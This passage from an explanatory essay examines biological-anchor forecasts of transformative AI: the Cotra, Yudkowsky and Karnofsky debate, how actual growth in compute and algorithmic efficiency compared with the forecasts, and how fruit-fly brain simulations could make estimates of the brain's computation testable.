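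A dollar bought about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP would have cost $10<sup>16</sup>, far more than anyone could pay. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit. From all of this, she estimated the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

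The anchors differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, but four of the six led to dates within 20 years of 2050. When Alexander used his own weights and assumed lower spending, slower hardware growth and faster algorithmic progress, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. These similar dates are less reassuring than they look, because with exponential growth even very different requirements can produce similar dates.

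### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about the future of AI as a teenager in the 1990s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the date of AGI depends on the available hardware, on how much researchers know, and on how much hardware AGI needs at each level of knowledge. In symbols, let H(t) be the hardware available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge, and R(K) the compute required by builders who know K. AGI becomes possible in the first year when:

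H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

Forecasters can graph the growth of available computing power fairly well, but they have no good graph of the growth in knowledge about how to build AGI. They know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI would require, except that the requirement falls as knowledge grows. Brain-based estimates measure the computing power used by evolution's design, not the amount required by any design engineers know how to build. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with energy use. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

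He was confident that expert builders could eventually match a human mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain can perform only about 100 steps in succession during a quick act of perception. It compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. One fast processor can do 1,000 parallel operations in sequence, but splitting a calculation among 1,000 slow processors doesn't always speed it up, because each step may depend on the last. Word-processing software running at 100 steps a second might need a billion processors, even though the task doesn't inherently require that much computation.

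Computers also have an advantage in precision. A network of noisy synapses would need many more parts than a transistor circuit to add two 16-bit numbers exactly. Yudkowsky also thinks evolution has had too little time to make general intelligence efficient. He estimates that the brain's computation uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after each spike.

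The points about speed and precision are good reasons to think a better design is possible. The point about energy is weaker, because a brain could waste energy on every spike and still use very few spikes to solve a problem. Forecasters can't use any of these points to work out when someone will find the better design, as Yudkowsky accepts. He declined to name a year, though he thought AGI would probably come well before 2050.

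The hardware and knowledge in his formula are also less independent than they look. In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, Carl Shulman argued that compute deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and test. Hardware growth is therefore some evidence about knowledge, but not enough to predict a date.

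### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra's method puts a rough limit on how late AGI will arrive rather than pinpointing the date. Her model estimates when one expensive route to AGI will become affordable, and AGI will come sooner if somebody finds a cheaper route first. Forecasters can therefore use the estimate without knowing which route will succeed.

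This works only if the expensive route would succeed, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since added other kinds of training, so nobody has tested his exact prediction. But large neural networks trained by gradient descent have gone far beyond GPT-4, so Karnofsky's assumption has held up better.

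The two also disagreed about Moravec. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, and pointed out that Cotra had done almost exactly that. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit the law very well, and that Moravec's 1988 prediction of 2010 to 2020 would be impressive if AGI arrived around 2060, as Karnofsky then expected. Most people in 1988 would have dismissed the idea altogether. This is a fair defence of Moravec's judgement, but it doesn't show that his estimate of the brain's computing power was right.

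Karnofsky was unwilling to bet that the first AGI would run software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain's. Steven Byrnes guesses that engineers could save a factor of about 100, which is about the most Karnofsky would accept.

### What happened when AI passed the lifetime anchor

At 2020 prices, the lifetime anchor's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have cost about $10 million. Cotra thought this was implausibly cheap because several companies could already have afforded it, yet none had produced transformative AI. She also noted that many neural networks need far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She therefore multiplied the estimate by a factor centred on 1,000, which raised it to about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

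Developers soon passed the unadjusted figure. Training GPT-3 took roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and by June 2025 more than 30 models had each used over 10<sup>25</sup>, according to Epoch AI data quoted by Longterm Wiki. If the largest runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's level, they would have reached about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2026, the equivalent of 200 human lifetimes. That is still below Cotra's adjusted figure, but she also allowed for better algorithms. With that allowance, the largest runs probably passed 10<sup>27</sup> around 2024.

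Alexander remarked in 2022 that if 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a lifetime's worth of compute, were enough, OpenAI should have created human-level AI by accident while developing GPT-4. It didn't, so that much compute was not enough for the methods of the time, though it might still be enough for a learning algorithm like the brain's. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes points out that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered, however little compute it would need.

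Byrnes also thinks Cotra's factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations. He estimates that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would use about 200 kilowatts on existing hardware, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Multiplying by another 1,000 because machines are less efficient than living things would make it 200 megawatts. He would instead lower the compute estimate, since he expects code for the brain's own algorithm to need less compute than a simulation of neurons.

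His argument is sound if the brain has such an algorithm and engineers can write it down, which he assumes for the sake of argument. But it leaves out what a baby inherits from evolution, which shaped the brain's structure and drives before learning began. Even if 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is enough for a brain that starts with these advantages, a system that has to find substitutes for them might need more.

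Even for transformers, passing the anchor in 2023 with an inefficient method doesn't show what a better method could do with the same compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 2026 should achieve what would have taken about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> in 2020.

### The number that mattered most

Nobody can score Cotra's median date until AGI arrives, but people can already check her assumptions. In a 2026 review, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander uses a comparison by John Crox of her assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. The key measure is effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. The table shows how many times larger each quantity was expected to become every year, and how fast it really grew:

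| Quantity | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The expected growth in computing, 2.8, is implied by the other two expected figures. Cotra came close on spending and hardware prices, and so foresaw much of the boom in data centres. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth in effective compute.

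Forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed annual growth in compute. The middle anchors' 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP is ten billion times GPT-3's 10<sup>23</sup>, a gap that takes 18 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year but less than ten at 10.7-fold. Cotra's full model gave later dates partly because it included higher anchors and capped spending. Davidson's model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it, the date moved to 2030.

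Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a new and difficult task, but later research found that efficiency improves faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have more left to discover. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

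In 2021, Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's forecast assumed algorithms would improve too slowly. If her assumption were right, he wrote, researchers should be able to match GPT-2 using methods from before the transformer and only about twice the compute, which he didn't believe. He also expected new methods to make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that hasn't happened, since transformers and gradient descent remained in use and improved much faster than Cotra expected.

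The actual rate of algorithmic progress is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which Byrnes revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year for models that match a level of ability others have already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that this result depends on a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3. Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure progress at the frontier of efficiency or of ability.

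### Whether anyone has tested the brain figure

Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors fit well with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. This gives some support to her training estimates, but very little to the brain figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s behind them. At 10.7-fold growth a year, a tenfold change in the compute needed for training moves the date by only about a year. A tenfold error in the brain figure might change the training requirement a hundredfold, because a larger network also needs more examples, but that would still move the date by only about two years. By comparison, Alexander found that uncertainty about a single growth rate can move the forecast by more than a decade.

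The hardware forecasts don't test the estimate of the brain's computing power either. Moravec was right about the speed of supercomputers and Kurzweil was wrong about the price of chips, but neither result depends on how much computing the brain does.

A computer that did everything the brain can do at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would confirm Carlsmith's estimate that this speed is enough, but a faster computer's failure wouldn't refute it, because the software might be at fault. In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer was already 400 times as fast, but nobody knew how to program it to do what the brain does.

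## What would make an estimate of the brain's computation meaningful

To make an estimate of the brain's computing power testable, its author has to say what the computer is supposed to do and show that this task requires the details they counted. This is hard for a human brain, but researchers can now attempt much of it for a fly.

### Conditions for a useful figure

An estimate needs a target, such as emulating one particular brain or matching a brain's abilities. For emulation, Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons, and they also grade its wiring, its range of cell types and its capacity to change with experience. These standards don't apply to AGI, which needn't have neurons. An estimate for AGI should specify the abilities, the standard of performance and how long the system must go on learning. If the target isn't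 stated, readers may confuse the computation needed to copy a brain with the computation needed to do its intellectual work.

Anyone who estimates the brain's computation should also say whether the figure is enough compute for AGI or the minimum required. Otherwise, forecasters may conclude that AGI can't arrive until computers reach that figure. One working system would show that an amount is enough, but proving it is the minimum would require ruling out every more efficient program, which nobody knows how to do.

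The level of detail also needs evidence. The best evidence comes from removing a detail and measuring what the model loses. Otherwise, modellers may include details that have no effect or leave out ones that matter. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran a model of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons, on a single reconfigurable chip. Each neuron's state took up 41 bits, too many for the chip's own memory, so Ye tried shorter formats. Ye tested the model on 10,000 handwritten digits, using a trained readout to identify each digit from the activity of 554 neurons.

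| Format | Digits correct | Answers changed | Average error in firing rate (spikes per second) | Spikes reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 bits | 86.91% | (reference) | (reference) | (reference) |
| 24 bits, efficient coding | 86.91% | 0 | 0.07–0.23 | 42% |
| 24 bits, simple rounding | 87.82% | 987 | 9.6–18.5 | 1% |

The simple format suppressed 63% of the model's spikes, yet the model's score on the digits rose slightly. Judged by that score alone, the lost precision would seem not to matter. The efficient format preserved every answer and kept firing rates nearly correct, but it reproduced fewer than half of the spikes exactly, so it is good enough only if the target doesn't include exact spikes. Digit recognition is also a poor test of a fly model, because flies don't need to recognize digits.

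Small details in a brain model can visibly change how it behaves. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran Shiu's model of the fly brain on twelve Intel chips. The chips could store connection strengths only up to a limit, so the team had to weaken 1,091 of about 15 million connections. They confirmed in a separate simulation that this change alone made one group of neurons fire slightly too fast.

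Modellers should measure a model's parameters where they can, because degeneracy lets wrong values produce the right behaviour. The connectome itself may also need checking. In the one that Minnick and colleagues used, a Kenyon cell has about 37 outgoing synaptic links on average, compared with about 200 in an earlier map of a fly brain. In addition, 4% of the synapses join neurons to themselves, and the map's makers think most of these are errors. Wrong parameters can also distort the estimate of computing power by changing how often neurons fire. The neurons of the simulated fly's mushroom body each fired about 39 times a second while it searched for food, whereas Carlsmith assumes a rate of 0.1 to 1 times a second for neurons in the human brain.

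A model should also predict results that its builders didn't use to fit it, since almost any model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce the data it was fitted to. In living flies, a bitter taste suppresses the feeding response to sugar. Minnick and colleagues expected their model to get this wrong, because the bitter pathway's last step before the feeding motor neuron is mostly excitatory, but the model suppressed the response too. This is better evidence for the wiring than a match produced by tuning.

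An estimate in FLOP/s alone can lead someone to buy a computer that spends most of its time waiting for data. Ye's program had to read and rewrite every neuron's state 10,000 times a second, which would have required 17 gigabytes of traffic a second to external memory, but the chip's connection could carry only 2.56. The model ran in real time only because the shorter format let the states fit on the chip. A neuron can have up to 11,200 targets, and Ye also cut the remaining traffic by more than half by storing one record for each spike instead of one for each target. The results were identical, and a count of the arithmetic alone would not include most of the improvement.

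Finally, an estimate should show which input affects the result most. The simplest way to find out is to vary one input at a time over its plausible range. Researchers can then see what to measure next and avoid spending heavily on measuring a number that barely affects the result.

### Working through the fruit fly

Suppose the goal is to run Minnick and colleagues' fly model in real time. The model has 172,433 neurons and 11.75 million connections, which comprise 35.7 million synapses. The estimate would then be of enough compute to run this model, but not necessarily enough for everything a fly does.

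One way to estimate it is Carlsmith's synapse-count formula, using the firing rates and FLOP per spike that he assumes for people. Another is to count the operations that a typical simulation performs on each neuron. In Ye's version of the model, which uses nearly the same equations, each time step of 0.1 milliseconds changes two numbers:

v′ = v + 0.0050(I − v) + 0.0049g

g′ = g − 0.0198g

Here v is the neuron's voltage above its resting level, g is the fading effect of recent spikes from other neurons, and I is any steady input from outside. The two lines take seven additions, subtractions and multiplications in total. The program must also check whether v has passed the threshold and whether the neuron is still recovering from its last spike, so ten operations per update is a reasonable round number.

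| What the program updates | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses when a spike arrives, low estimate | 35.7 million × 0.1 spikes a second × 1 FLOP | 4 × 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Synapses when a spike arrives, high estimate | 35.7 million × 1 spike a second × 100 FLOP | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Every neuron, every millisecond | 172,433 × 1,000 × 10 FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Every neuron, every 0.1 milliseconds | 172,433 × 10,000 × 10 FLOP | 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> |

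Minnick and colleagues used the last method. Their step of 0.1 milliseconds is the default setting of Brian 2, a standard program for simulating neurons, rather than a value measured in a fly. With that step, updating the neurons takes between 5 and 5,000 times as much computation as the synapse-count formula gives.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such short steps are necessary. They simulated the fly brain with steps of 0.1 milliseconds and then 1 millisecond, rounding the delay at each synapse from 1.8 to 2 milliseconds for the longer steps. Most neurons fired at similar average rates in both simulations, so nine-tenths of the neuron updates were unnecessary for estimating those rates. A model of behaviour that depends on precise timing might still need them.

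Most updates are also to inactive neurons. In Wang and colleagues' test, which stimulated the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, only about 0.3% of the brain's neurons were active, and neurons across the whole brain averaged 0.1 spikes a second each. That is about 14,000 spikes a second in total, each reaching roughly 110 other neurons, so delivering them took only about 1.5 million additions a second. Updating all the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds took about 10,000 times as many operations.

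The two kinds of computing load are clear when the same model runs on different hardware. Wang and colleagues made all the neurons fire at random, varied the average rate, and made the connections so weak that spikes barely affected other neurons. The table shows how many seconds each system needed to simulate one second of activity in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

| Spikes per second per neuron | Brian 2 on an ordinary processor | Twelve Loihi 2 chips |
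|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 14.0 | 5.8 |

Brian 2 took only 38% longer to simulate 80 times as many spikes, because most of its work was the same whether or not neurons fired. The Loihi 2 chips took about 31 times longer. The time-step estimate is therefore a fair guide for Brian 2 and a spike count is a better guide for Loihi 2, but neither measures the computing power of a fly.

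The gap comes mostly from how people write the program. Between spikes, the equations for v and g have an exact solution, so a program could skip a neuron until a spike arrives and then calculate its voltage directly. It would also have to work out whether the voltage will cross the threshold later, because g keeps raising it for several milliseconds. That would take more operations per spike, but far fewer in total when most neurons are silent.

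Even without the time step, the estimate covers a factor of 1,000. The connectome has removed most of the uncertainty about the number of synapses, but not about firing rates or the FLOP needed per spike. A program could also combine all the synapses between two neurons into one connection, as Minnick and colleagues' program did, which would divide both ends of the range by three. Learning what each synapse has to compute would therefore improve the estimate for the fly more than counting synapses again.

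The fly's gap doesn't apply directly to people. A fly neuron in this model has about 200 synapses, whereas a human neuron has between 1,000 and 12,000. Updating 86 billion neurons every 0.1 milliseconds at 10 FLOP would take about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, which is inside Carlsmith's range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. In the fly, the same method gives a result above the whole range. Multiplying human estimates by the fly's gap would add an error that comes from the fly's anatomy and a programmer's choices.

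### Finding the smallest model that still works

These calculations give the amount of computation needed to run a particular model, but a smaller model might behave just as well. Minnick and colleagues tested this crudely by deleting neurons from their simulated fly. After they removed 20% at random, the fly still reached an average of 2.5 of the three odour sources in an arena. When they instead removed only the 1% with the most synapses, it reached none and its legs almost stopped moving. The number of neurons a model needs therefore depends heavily on which ones it keeps.

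*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar et al., 2026) turns such deletions into a systematic search. The researcher specifies a task, how much performance the model may lose, and how often it may fail. The search always keeps the neurons that receive the stimulus and the motor neurons that produce the response, so that it can't meet these limits by removing the task itself. It then removes other neurons in groups and checks how the model performs. Finally, it tests the best reduced models with random parameter values that it did not use in the search.

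The team tried this on a published model of fly walking with 4,604 neurons. Its makers had already found that 148 of them were enough to produce a walking rhythm: one neuron that receives the command, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which carry signals between other neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues tested that circuit and several variations with 32 new sets of parameters. The loss in the table is the average fall in a rhythm score that runs from 0 to 1, and they allowed a loss of up to 0.05.

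| Neurons kept | Average loss | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Command and motor neurons only (145) | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| With the three interneurons (148) | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
| With any one of the three missing (147) | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| With a fourth interneuron (149) | 0.0004 | 32 of 32 |
| Random sets of 221 that include the three | 0.015–0.024 | 32 of 32 |
| Random sets of 221 that omit the three | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |

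Replacing any of the three interneurons with its partner of the same type on the other side of the body also stopped the rhythm. An estimate needs this kind of evidence because it shows which neurons the model needs for the task and which make no difference.

It also shows how much the answer depends on the target. In the worst of the 32 tests, the 148-neuron circuit lost 0.332 of its score, so it would fail a standard that applied to each test separately. Adding the fourth interneuron, which seems unnecessary when judged by the average, reduces that worst loss to 0.004. If the permitted average loss rises to 0.10, at least two other sets of 148 or 149 neurons are also good enough. The reduced circuit also reportedly keeps its rhythm but no longer changes speed with command strength, which would seriously handicap a fly.

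The necessary neurons also depend on the task. In another comparison, the search kept ten interneurons when the motor neurons had to produce a strong rhythm on average, but only four when enough motor neurons had to take part. The two sets shared three neurons, so a model that combined these solutions to do both tasks would need eleven. A fly performs many more tasks, and if each adds a few neurons, the smallest model that can do them all could be nearly as large as the original.

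Mahdavi and colleagues also applied the search to a simpler model of the whole male fly nervous system, with 176,422 neurons. The reduced model had to reproduce the motor neurons' response when all the sensory neurons were stimulated. The 18,752 sensory and motor neurons failed to do this every time on their own. Adding 93 neurons chosen by the search brought the loss to 0.462, within the team's limit of 0.5, but a model that loses nearly half of the response isn't a convincing replacement for a fly. A larger version, with 62,844 neurons removed, is more impressive. Its loss was only 0.007, compared with an average of 0.727 when the team removed the same number at random. But removing 36% of the neurons makes little difference to an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

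High removal rates can also be misleading. In a 2,488-neuron model of part of the nerve cord, the search removed everything except the 72 protected neurons. Those 72 already reproduced 95% of the response, so the result reflects the choice of protected neurons more than it reflects the circuit.

The method has other limits. Its results all come from simulations, and a neuron that can be deleted from a model may be essential to a living fly. The walking test is partly circular, because researchers had found the 148-neuron circuit with the same simulator and the same goal. The search is also unreliable. Five of seven attempts reached 148 or an equally small set, but one stopped at 4,046. Deleting neurons doesn't reduce running time, because the walking program still does arithmetic for them. The method also removes whole neurons, whereas the largest disagreements about the human brain concern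 the detail within each neuron. Researchers would have to combine it with tests of time steps, numerical precision and dendrites to turn a small circuit into an estimate of computing power.

### Measuring what neurons do to each other

Reducing a faulty model to its smallest version may not correct its faults. Minnick and colleagues' fly model uses the same strength, 0.275 millivolts, for every synapse in the nervous system. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing such assumptions with measurements. The effectome would be a map of how strongly each neuron affects every other neuron in a living fly.

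Recording the neurons isn't enough, because two neurons may rise and fall together only because a third drives both. More data of the same kind won't remove this error. Pospisil and colleagues would instead make some neurons sensitive to light and stimulate them with a laser that flickers at random. The experimenter controls the flicker, so it has no connection with anything else happening in the brain. If L is the laser's strength, X the activity of the stimulated neuron and Y the activity of another neuron a moment later, then in the simplest case:

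effect of X on Y = Cov(Y, L) ÷ Cov(X, L)

Cov, or covariance, measures how much two quantities vary together. If a unit of laser light raises X by 2 and Y by 0.6, then each unit of X raises Y by 0.3. Economists and statisticians use the same technique, called instrumental variables, when they can't run a fully controlled experiment.

A fly has roughly 10<sup>10</sup> possible pairs of neurons, far too many to measure one at a time. Only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse, so the team initially assumes that the effects between neurons in the other pairs are close to zero. The team can revise this assumption if the data contradict it, which matters because chemicals can carry signals between neurons that share no synapse. In simulations of the fly brain, using the connectome this way reduced the data needed at least tenfold.

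The team also used the connectome to decide which neurons to measure first. They treated the brain as a linear system, in which the next moment's activity is the present activity multiplied by a table of connection strengths, and looked for patterns of activity that sustain themselves. On average, about 50 neurons account for most of each of the ten strongest patterns, and about 500 for most of each of the next 90. The strongest pattern matched a visual circuit, recently described by other researchers, that compares motion on the two sides of the fly. Small groups like these would be practical to study individually. But the thousandth pattern is still about a tenth as strong as the first, so a full account of the brain would require a very large number of experiments.

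So far, Pospisil and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation, with favourable settings for laser strength and noise. Experimenters would have to select a small set of neurons, stimulate each one independently, record their voltages within milliseconds and find the same cells in the connectome. The technology for each step exists, but nobody had combined all four in a fly when the team published its plan. The measurements would also describe small effects in one state of the brain, and they could change when the fly walks, sleeps or learns. Measurements from several states would still be a much better basis for a model than one number applied to every synapse.

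The effectome would help researchers decide which connections a model can leave out, and whether a simple sum of inputs predicts a neuron's response or the model needs more detail. Estimates of the FLOP needed per spike lack this evidence, although the effectome wouldn't give a FLOP/s figure by itself.

### From a fly to a mouse and a human

Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for the mouse scales up without that evidence. It allows 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, depending on how much detail the model includes. The fly model needs about 0.1 million FLOP/s per neuron with Brian 2's default time step. If human neurons need as much computation as mouse neurons, a human brain would need about 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, but this estimate is only as good as the choice of detail.

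To justify that choice with experiments on flies, researchers would need to know that the same details matter in mammals. This is plausible for basic properties, such as how a synapse's size affects its strength. It is less plausible for dendrites, which are much more elaborate in a large cortical neuron, or for how synapses change during months of learning. Researchers would have to check each rule in at least some mammalian circuits where they can measure both wiring and activity.

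The effectome method would also need mammalian brains to have small circuits that scientists can study separately. A mouse has about 10<sup>16</sup> possible pairs of neurons, a million times as many as a fly. A connectome could rule out nearly all of them, but if each neuron contacts a few thousand others, hundreds of billions of effects would be left to measure. Researchers could estimate them all only if neurons of the same type behaved so similarly that measuring a sample was enough. The cortex's many feedback loops could make this difficult, because the effect of one neuron may depend on what thousands of others are doing.

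Searching for a smaller model would also take a lot of computing time at human scale. Mahdavi and colleagues tested 1,200 combinations of neurons in the fly's nervous system. The largest human-scale simulation ran roughly 100 times slower than real time, so testing 1,200 combinations on a one-minute task would occupy its 14,012 graphics chips for about 83 days. People also do many tasks that take far longer than a minute. The search would be practical only if researchers could test parts of the brain separately and trust that the results still held when they put the parts together.

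Researchers building AGI could test the system's abilities without matching any neurons. Once they had a working system, they could measure its computing power directly. An estimate made before then would depend on whether the simplified model of the brain keeps everything those abilities require.

The larval zebrafish would be a good test of the whole method before anyone relies on it for people. It has roughly as many neurons as a fly, but it is a vertebrate, and researchers can record activity in most of its brain at once. Using only what they had learned from flies and worms, they could write down in advance which details and how much computing power a fish model will need to reproduce a chosen set of behaviours, including some learned ones. They could then build the model, remove details one at a time and see how far off their predictions were.
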